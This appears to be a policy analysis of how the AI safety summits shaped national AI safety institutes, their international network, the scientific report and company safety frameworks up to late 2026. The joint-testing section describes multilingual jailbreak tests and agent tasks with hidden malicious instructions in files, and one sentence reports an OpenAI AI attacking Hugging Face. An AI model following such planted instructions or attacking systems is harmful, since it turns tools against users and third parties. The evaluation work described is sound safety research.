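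Britain, South Korea, France and India, the four countries that have hosted the main summits in this series, each announced an institute within two weeks of a summit they were hosting or co-chairing. This is the most consistent pattern in the record, and it supports the deadline view. The hosts might have created institutes anyway, since a government that offers to host a summit on AI is probably already interested in the subject, but the dates are hard to explain without the summits.

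Australia does not fit the pattern. Digital Watch included it among the governments that had announced "similar initiatives" by late 2024, but the Australian government did not announce a national institute until November 2025, 18 months after signing the Seoul Declaration and three months before the next summit. Australia had no institute and no summit to host, so campaigners could make the fullest use of its signature.

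### How many institutes the Seoul text could have caused

Before the meeting on 21 May 2024, five of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent had an institute or an equivalent body: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU. The Atlantic Council's account of the signing lists the same five. Canada had announced funding for one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* described the agreement that day as bringing together institutes "that have already been established".

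| Position before the leaders met | Signatories | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Institute or equivalent body | Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, the EU | Kept it |
| Money announced | Canada | Opened an institute in November 2024 |
| Plan, announced at the meeting | South Korea | Opened an institute in November 2024 |
| No known institute | Australia, France | Announced institutes in 2025 |
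| No known institute | Germany, Italy | No clear evidence of a national institute |

The signed text could therefore have caused at most two institutes, those of France and Australia. Germany would make a third if Kore and Dhawan are right to name it in a "second wave", but they give no date, budget or name for a German body. South Korea would add one more if the influence of a draft counts. Even a generous count attributes only four institutes to Seoul, and seven of the eleven signatories had already founded, funded or announced theirs when the leaders reached agreement.

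France is the weaker of the two firmer cases. It may already have been planning its evaluation centre in May, and it knew it would host the next summit, which the leaders mention in the last paragraph of the declaration. Without France, Australia is the only one left. The statement also did not lead all its signatories to join the network they had said they wanted. Digital Watch's late-2024 list of members omits Germany and Italy, which had signed, and includes Kenya, which had not.

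Germany and Italy could rely on the EU AI Office, whose safety unit tests models on behalf of all the member states. They may have thought a national institute unnecessary however seriously they took the declaration, so their not having one is weaker evidence against the seeding view. The same is true of several other European governments that signed at Bletchley.

### Bletchley signatories that built nothing

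Ten of the 29 parties that the UK government lists under the Bletchley Declaration have founded or announced an institute: Britain, the United States, and the eight that followed them. Another five are doubtful cases.

- Germany and Israel appear in Kore and Dhawan's second wave without any supporting detail.
- Brazil does too, and the two authors report that it announced an institute at the Paris summit, but for environmental uses of AI.
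- Kenya had announced an initiative by late 2024, according to Digital Watch. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute or office anywhere in Africa in August 2025.
- China had a "Chinese AI Safety Network" by 2024. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether the projects on its website were its own or work that its members would have done anyway.

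None of these surveys lists an institute in the other 14 signatories, which are Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. So roughly half of the signatories built no institute, or about two thirds if the doubtful cases also built none. Four of the 14 are EU members with a share in the AI Office, which leaves ten with no body of any kind. New Zealand, which joined the declaration in October 2024, would be the eleventh.

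Lack of money and expertise partly explains this. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Britain had offered at the summit to help other countries build their capability, and the UK government's testing statement singled out developing countries for support. Nearly two years later, Nigeria, Rwanda and Kenya still had no institute, and the African researchers were asking for one that the whole continent could share.

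The parties that built institutes were largely those invited to the summit's second day. The eleven parties invited that day were the same ones that later signed at Seoul.

| | Parties | With an institute | Doubtful | None known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the second-day meeting | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreed to the declaration only | 18 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Both groups agreed to the declaration, so it cannot explain this gap. The gap also remains without the cases that the earlier history explains. Excluding Britain and the United States, which announced their institutes before the second day of the summit, seven of the first group's other nine members have institutes. Excluding the EU and Singapore as well, five of seven do. In the second group, only India has clearly founded one.

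One possible cause of the gap is the testing statement from the second day, whose plan to invest in public testing describes the work of a safety institute much more closely than anything in the declaration does. The other is selection, which must explain a large part of the gap because the two groups differed so much in wealth alone. A comparison of 29 governments cannot show whether selection explains all of it.

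### How far governments copied one another

Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes as perhaps the first model for governing AI that several governments have adopted in a similar form. They say that the British, American and Japanese institutes "were all heavily influenced" by the British process that culminated in the Bletchley summit. They do not try to establish this influence, and they say that explaining why such institutes emerged is beyond the scope of their work.

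Their claim is narrower than it seems. One of the three institutes is British, so it naturally reflects the British process. The evidence for that process's influence on the American institute is good for its name but weaker for its work, most of which Biden had already assigned to NIST. That leaves Japan, where the Cabinet Office's slides support their claim. They also credit a process that ended with the summit. They begin their history with the taskforce of April 2023, so the model other governments could copy was older than the declaration.

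The resemblance is weaker among the later institutes. France and India tied theirs to wider plans for innovation. Araujo and colleagues foresaw this in 2024, when they suggested that a second wave with more emphasis on the benefits of AI might appeal to developing countries. They noted that people in India were at least as interested in health, education and farming. Because the institutes do such different work, it is hard to say exactly what Britain gave the later ones beyond a name that other governments recognised.

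Governments may also have wanted an institute to keep their place in international talks, which is the reason Mohanty and Bharadwaj gave for India to found one. Araujo and colleagues count some bodies without the official name as institutes because other analysts do so, their governments sometimes describe them that way, and they act as institutes internationally. In 2024, they expected the Digital Trust Centre to represent Singapore at the first meeting of the international network. On that basis, the prospect of a network could lead a government to create an "institute" by choosing a body to represent it.

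If so, the Seoul texts had an effect that the count of new bodies doesn't capture, since they proposed the network. But countries did not need an institute to join. Kenya and Australia were both members in 2024, and neither had one. Mohanty and Bharadwaj's own evidence suggests that India could probably have stayed involved in the discussions without an institute, since it was invited to both summits before it had one. Their argument is better evidence of what campaigners thought would persuade a government than of what actually persuaded it.

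The count for Seoul has a further limit, because a plan that a government announced before May 2024 may still have been a result of Bletchley. Japan's institute is not in that count because it opened three months earlier, yet it is the one for which the influence of the events of November 2023 is best documented. Those events may have influenced Canada's institute too, but nobody has documented it. Six of the eight later institutes remain possible effects of Bletchley: those of Japan, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia. For five of them, the evidence is mostly a matter of dates. Only Japan has official papers from the founding months that name the examples it followed, which were the institutes in Britain and the United States.

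## The scientific report, the network and the company commitments

Any government can found an AI safety institute, so domestic plans could explain almost every institute that now exists. The summits also produced an international scientific report, a network linking the institutes, and a set of safety promises from companies in several countries, all of which needed several parties to agree. These should be the hardest cases for the ratification view, because one government's plan cannot amount to an agreement among many. Even so, much of the preparation for them was national.

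### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, in leading a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. He and his co-authors were to assess existing research on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced systems and suggest priorities for further research. The UK government expected later summits to draw on their findings. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention the report. Governments agreed to the report alongside the declaration, as they did the plan for testing models.

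Britain supplied most of what the report needed. Bengio already sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce, and ministers assigned the report's secretariat to the new institute in its founding paper, which was ready to print on 1 November. The press release about international support for Bengio came out the next day. The other governments evidently accepted a chair and a host that Britain had already arranged.

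According to CSIS, a panel of international experts was to write a report in two parts. Britain's science department released the interim part in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The full report followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and a second edition appeared in February 2026. Both came out shortly before a summit, the first in Paris and the next in New Delhi, so the summits have set the timetable for publication. The second edition also goes beyond the original two-part plan, a modest sign that the project will last.

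Brookings says the approach follows that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In 2024, Brookings doubted that such a process could keep up with AI, which changes faster than the climate. So far, the AI report has been much quicker than the IPCC's full assessments, which come several years apart.

The two differ more in how they are organised. The climate panel's members are governments, whereas the AI report has a chair, a group of authors and a secretariat inside a British government body. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the report "UK-funded" in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She lists it among several efforts that have moved largely in isolation, and hopes that the UN's scientific panel on AI and its accompanying dialogue can bring them together.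 The UN panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment on 1 July 2026. The General Assembly created that panel, so no single government could dissolve it, but a British minister could stop the AI safety report by withdrawing its money and staff, unless another government took it over.

The report is a nationally hosted project with international backing, not yet an international institution. Britain could have commissioned Bengio without holding a summit, but other governments would have found a purely British report easier to ignore.

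### From a statement of intent to a network

The network is more plausibly a product of the summits' texts than the national institutes are. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU expressed only an ambition to develop a network. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco. They wrote in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) that they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul text. The founding papers of the British and American institutes contain nothing comparable, and Japanese officials cited foreign institutes, rather than a declaration, as their examples.

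NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a different account of the network's origin. It states that the network "was founded by" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called, and does not mention Seoul. The United States did host the first meeting, and it was already building its own links abroad. The American and British institutes had signed a memorandum on cooperation in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, and technical work with the EU's AI Office had begun by that autumn, Brookings reports.

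Without the Seoul statement, pairs of institutes would probably have kept making agreements like these. It is less likely that they would have formed a group that included Kenya, which had no institute and had not signed the statement. The same ten members were still listed in July 2026. India was not among them, although it had announced an institute and hosted a summit in the meantime.

Delegates at the network's first meeting also pledged $11 million for research on protecting people from fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a note by an American advocacy group. The money was for that research and did not give the network its own budget.

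### What the joint tests found

The members' most concrete joint work has been three tests of AI models. They designed all three mainly to learn how to test, so the scores matter less than the reasons they varied.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
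| Languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; three members for cybersecurity |

For the pilot, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met every week and ran the same openly available model on three easy public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that models probably already scored too well on two of the three for the results to be informative.

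Even on school mathematics problems, the institutes got different scores for the same model. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The teams exchanged code, reviewed the model's answers together and found that they had extracted its final answers differently and set different limits on how long it could reason. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, close to the American figure and to Britain's 94.8.

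The gap was larger in reading comprehension, where the United States scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3 on a scale that combines how many of the model's answers are right with how much of the correct answer it finds. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and, unlike the others, had told the model to reason step by step. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and still disagree about what it can do.

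This is the best argument that the network does something its members cannot do separately. An institute working alone that measured 89.9 per cent would have had little reason to suspect its software. But the pilot needed only three institutes, and they could have compared results without a network of ten.

The next exercise made better use of the network's wide membership. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into as many as nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the models in every language. Another AI model then judged the responses, and people from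 the participating institutes checked its judgements in languages they knew.

The safeguards were slightly less effective in other languages than in English, though generally within 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would sometimes open with a warning and then give partial instructions for the harmful act. The AI judge was useful as a first pass but missed subtle cases. Vij and colleagues call these results indicative because they come from a single run in each language and there were few people to check them.

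By July 2025, the members had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the Singaporean part, the institutes gave two models simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions, and some were so vague that the agent could leak private data by mistake.

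UK AISI reports that the models passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in English. The best result for any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, whereas top scores in the earlier conversational tests had reached about 99 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models, the tasks and the amount of data all changed. An agent could fail by acting harmfully, by refusing a harmless request or, on some of the vaguer tasks, by being unable to use the tools.

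The institutes did not share this work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded each member's role in all three exercises. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, money and model access it requires. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya went from annotating responses to writing ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that runs tests others have designed.

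### Whether the network has become nominal

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the agent tests. Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and concludes from the American withdrawal that the network's coordinating function is "increasingly nominal". Rost makes this point briefly in a longer assessment of the British institute.

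He is right about the joint tests. Vij and colleagues do not list the United States for the language exercise either. But Adan and colleagues count it as absent only from the agent tests, presumably because it contributed to another part of the second exercise. The larger problem is that nobody has published a new joint test since then. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted three, the last 16 months old.

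But the United States remained in the network and hosted its members in San Diego in December 2025. There they dropped "safety" from the name, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes what the joint tests had mostly been about. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names.

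After San Diego the members turned to writing guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions they published in February 2026. Some of the points are elementary, such as that an evaluation should have a clear objective. The more demanding ones include that evaluators should report how uncertain their results are and consider how a system performs in different languages, which the members had observed themselves.

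The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and released their first full guidance document. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes also published papers on three of the five open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French paper, on working with limited resources, advises evaluators to ask first what decision their results might change and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper investigation is worthwhile. The members planned to write about agents next.

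The guidance is useful but narrow. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES (the network's new name), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends checking for questions that a model may have seen in training, keeping the scoring identical when comparing models, and checking automatic marking against human judgement. The last recommendation matches what the institutes learned from the language exercise.

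The members left out red-teaming, most testing of agents, human uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. Much of the British institute's work on dangerous capabilities falls into these categories. The network's first guidance document builds on a draft by NIST, so it is partly an international edition of an American one. Similarly, NIST says the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. It also says CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

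Cooperation faced a harder test in the autumn of 2026. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. The two governments had both been members of the network for almost two years, and Britain was its coordinator. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would have access to models before release after all. Accounts of the reversal, including NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, credit his lobbying and a meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles, and do not credit the network. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another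 country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The network meets and publishes, and the United States takes part, so "nominal" is too strong a word for it overall. The word fits well enough for one important kind of coordination, the testing of the newest models. Members do not decide together who will test these models, and access to them depends on companies and the US government.

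### The company commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul, raise the same dispute as the institutes. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and not to deploy a model that exceeded them.

Three of the companies had already written frameworks of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders met at Seoul. Each company tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models' capabilities became. The Seoul commitments ask for much the same thing, so their drafters were evidently extending an existing practice to more companies. Anthropic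 and OpenAI were largely endorsing what they already did, while Google DeepMind's timing fits better with the view that the summit acted as a deadline.

Brookings compares the Seoul commitments with two earlier sets, the voluntary commitments that the White House first obtained in July 2023 and the international code of conduct for AI developers. It finds the Seoul text less specific overall. The earlier sets included definite promises to red-team models, watermark AI-generated content, and publish fairly detailed reports on what systems can and cannot do. But only the Seoul text included a commitment to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Such a commitment was new in a text negotiated with governments, though Anthropic had been using a version of the idea for eight months.

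The other 13 signatories had no published framework with such thresholds when they signed. They were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. At least seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and, in draft, xAI) had published one by the end of February 2025. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit that month.

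The company commitments have a better record than either declaration has with governments. The companies had a specific task and a date, and several that had shown no sign of a framework produced one on time. They may have had other reasons. The EU was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models in the same months, and companies that wanted to look responsible could see what their competitors were publishing. But the timing is hard to explain without the Seoul promise.

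The summit also brought in companies that were not on the White House list and that an American president would have struggled to recruit. Brookings points to China's Zhipu AI, and to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates. Brookings suggests that Beijing allowed Zhipu to sign as a "trial balloon", to see what would follow if leading Chinese companies joined such agreements.

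It is unclear how much the frameworks restrain the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and interprets the results, as Rost complains. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as a weakening, no outside body could demand a justification. Brookings had hoped in 2024 that the thresholds would lead to a common global approach, but Rost cites a later review by the evaluation organisation METR that found no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability.

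In October 2026 Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A month earlier, six companies, five of them Seoul signatories, had made new voluntary commitments at the White House. Companies can evidently make such commitments in whichever forum has political attention at the time.

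### The best case for the seeding view

The company commitments are the clearest evidence that a summit text changed what its signatories did. But they only weakly support the claim that the declarations created institutions, because the companies made them in a separate document that the leaders at Seoul merely noted. They also created policies inside companies, not a public institution. Bengio's report has lasted, but it is not in the declaration either, and Britain had the report's chair and secretariat ready before the other governments announced their support.

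The network is the strongest example of an institution produced by a summit text. No government could have formed it alone, the leaders proposed it in the annex to the Seoul Declaration, and its founders cited that annex when they launched it. It has since survived a change of name and a change of government in Washington. American plans may have mattered as much as the Seoul text, and NIST's account of the founding cannot be ruled out. Still, the documentary evidence that a summit text produced the network is stronger than the equivalent evidence for the national institutes.

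The network nevertheless depends on national money and staff for almost everything it does. Employees of national institutes ran its tests, checked the translations and wrote its papers. The British government coordinates it, and its guidance began with an American draft. Membership gave Kenya, which had no well-funded institute, a part in designing the tests but not the means to run them. The Seoul statement gave the institutes a reason to work together and a name for their joint work, but national governments still decided whether the institutes would exist.

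## Which institutions have lasted since 2025, and why

National governments fund and staff the AI safety institutes, so a change of government is a good test of what sustains them. If the declarations do, the institutes should weaken wherever leaders drop the language of the summits, whereas if domestic support does, they should depend on budgets, laws and ministers at home. Both explanations often predict the same outcome, because a government that loses interest in AI safety may drop the language and the funding together. The cases that help distinguish them are those in which a government dropped the language but kept funding its institute.

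An institute can also keep its staff while its budget shrinks, or keep both while ministers give it different work. Three countries have changed governing party since setting up their institutes: Britain in July 2024, the United States in January 2025 and South Korea in June 2025. All three institutes still exist, but the American one has much less influence than it did and says much less in public.

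### Britain kept paying

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 inherited an institute that Conservative ministers had created without an Act of Parliament. Labour could have closed it without a vote, and was not bound by the previous government's promise to fund it to the end of the decade.

Labour kept the institute, but Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. He said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the subjects of the institute's first evaluations.

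Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, and its institute lost nothing by it. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet point to Britain's continued spending on the institute and suggest that Britain was defending "the Bletchley legacy" rather than walking away from the summits. The French hosts had pushed the scientific report on AI risks to the margins and left the companies' safety promises out of the programme, and Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected security. Britain may also have refused as a courtesy to Washington, which did not sign either.

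The British institute now has far more money than its American counterpart, which was also announced in the autumn of 2023. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger American body, puts American funding at $15 million, including a loan, and British funding at almost six times that, which comes to nearly $90 million. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

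The British institute also has allies in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer, the institute contributes to the work of British regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, although it has no regulatory powers. In the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, both companies listed several vulnerabilities that British testers had found and none that American testers had found.

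Most of this support has domestic origins that predate the declaration. The head of GCHQ was already on the taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, when Ian Hogarth told the House of Lords that he was dealing with national security first. The new name made this emphasis on national security official.

The institute still has no statute. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and in November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make the institute more independent of ministers, but Parliament had passed no such law by autumn 2026. A future government could therefore close the institute as easily as Labour could have in 2024. The institute also depends on companies and another government for the models it tests, as became clear in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked two companies to withhold new ones.

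### How the American institute outlived the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because officials had always presented the institute as a response to that order, many people expected it to close. It survived partly because of its informality, which had also made it look vulnerable.

The order had given tasks to the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, but did not mention an institute, so revoking it did not abolish any institute by name. Most of the tasks were also complete. Biden's longest fixed deadline for NIST was 365 days, and it had passed the previous October. NIST also did not need the order to work on AI. Congress had directed it in a 2020 law to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and measurement and voluntary standards are its usual work.

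The funding did not depend on the order either. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the body received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, so its budget did not change when the presidency changed hands. Rob Reich remembers the institute running on "couch change" in 2024, which is a little hard to reconcile with those figures, but a unit can receive part of an agency's appropriation without Congress having authorised the unit itself.

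The US AI Safety Institute still had a small team of specialists and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the new administration disliked its name. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The centre would test commercial systems, examine foreign ones and represent the United States in international discussions.

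Biden's officials had set up the institute without a statute, so Lutnick could change its purpose without going to Congress. He could keep the testers and drop the parts he did not want. If Congress had made guidance on algorithmic discrimination one of the institute's legal duties, for instance, the new administration would have had to ignore the law, change it or cut the institute's funding.

The administration abandoned the vocabulary of Bletchley and Seoul within six months, but the budget stayed at $10 million a year, which weakens the claim that declarations sustain institutes. That is a small sum, though, and the government may have seen little to gain by cutting it.

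### The American centre in 2026

The centre's technical work continued and in some respects grew. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies took part through a task force that Biden's officials had set up in 2024.

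The centre also took on work beyond testing new models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a partnership with the agency that handles much federal purchasing, a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems without exposing confidential data, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

The centre's political position nevertheless worsened. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was feuding with. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the government gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over as acting director, and the centre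 still had no permanent director in November.

The May announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says White House officials ordered its removal while they finished a new executive order. Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. According to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Agencies are to use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, and the order rules out compulsory licences.

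Testing models before release was already the centre's job, but some officials told the Journal they thought the order gave it to a new group. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. A national security memorandum from the same week discussed threats from AI and named security officials but not the centre. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute a central role in the same work.

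The ban on publishing had exceptions. After the Journal's report, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. It also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, which NIST lists among its news under the centre's latest name. The Associated Press therefore overstates slightly when it writes that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The public has mainly lost the assessments of leading American models.

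Transformer describes the centre as sidelined rather than threatened. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on Mythos's capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little effect on it. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing software vulnerability reports across the government, without including the centre.

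Growing official concern about AI, rather than a loss of interest in its risks, weakened the centre, which was the civilian body with the most experience of measuring the technology. The centre kept its budget and signed new agreements while the White House took a hands-off approach. Its troubles multiplied once models capable of serious cyberattacks had alarmed the White House and more powerful offices wanted control of the testing.

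In the autumn, after Trump began referring to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence", officials gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. In October, Trump created a body to coordinate federal policy, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and report to the president and his chief of staff.

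A week later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In April, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House would alter or bury inconvenient findings. Others thought being close to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

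Rost lists redundancy and the absence of single points of failure among the features of a resilient institution. The American centre is fragile by that standard. It is so small that losing three senior people would remove much of its leadership, and no law or independent board protects its work from quick changes by a secretary or presidential adviser.

### The attempt to put the centre into law

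On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year, twice the present allocation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

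Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure to the committee and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, then $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. Kratsios agreed at a hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can earn far more in industry.

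The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of energy, defence or state, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business. A larger proposal would have the centre license private auditors of AI companies, which would make it close to a regulator.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no bill from the package had reached the House floor, so none had become law. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December, but the Senate would also have to agree.

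The politicians and companies who asked for the centre to be kept gave mostly domestic reasons. Obernolte pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed that week that its AI had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had published a plan in June for a stronger centre with more duties, and its chief lobbyist praised the centre's sophisticated tests and its relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the centre, a civilian tester with no power over it, because the most likely alternative was a group of security officials who might delay its products. Its support is still evidence of what protects the centre, even if the motive is commercial.

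### Two readings of the new names

Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same that June. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats both changes as signs of a retreat and groups them with the summits' changing titles, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper accepts that each change had its own cause but argues that all of them moved attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

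There is good evidence that the institutes now cover a narrower range of harms. In 2023 the White House expected the American institute to give guidance on privacy and algorithmic discrimination. Its present mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Britain's institute also narrowed its scope by giving up work on bias.

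The American mandate also includes aims that have little to do with safety. The centre is to assess rival countries' systems and look for hidden flaws in them, help secure American "dominance" of international standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It is also industry's main contact in the government, an awkward role for a body that is supposed to find fault with industry's products.

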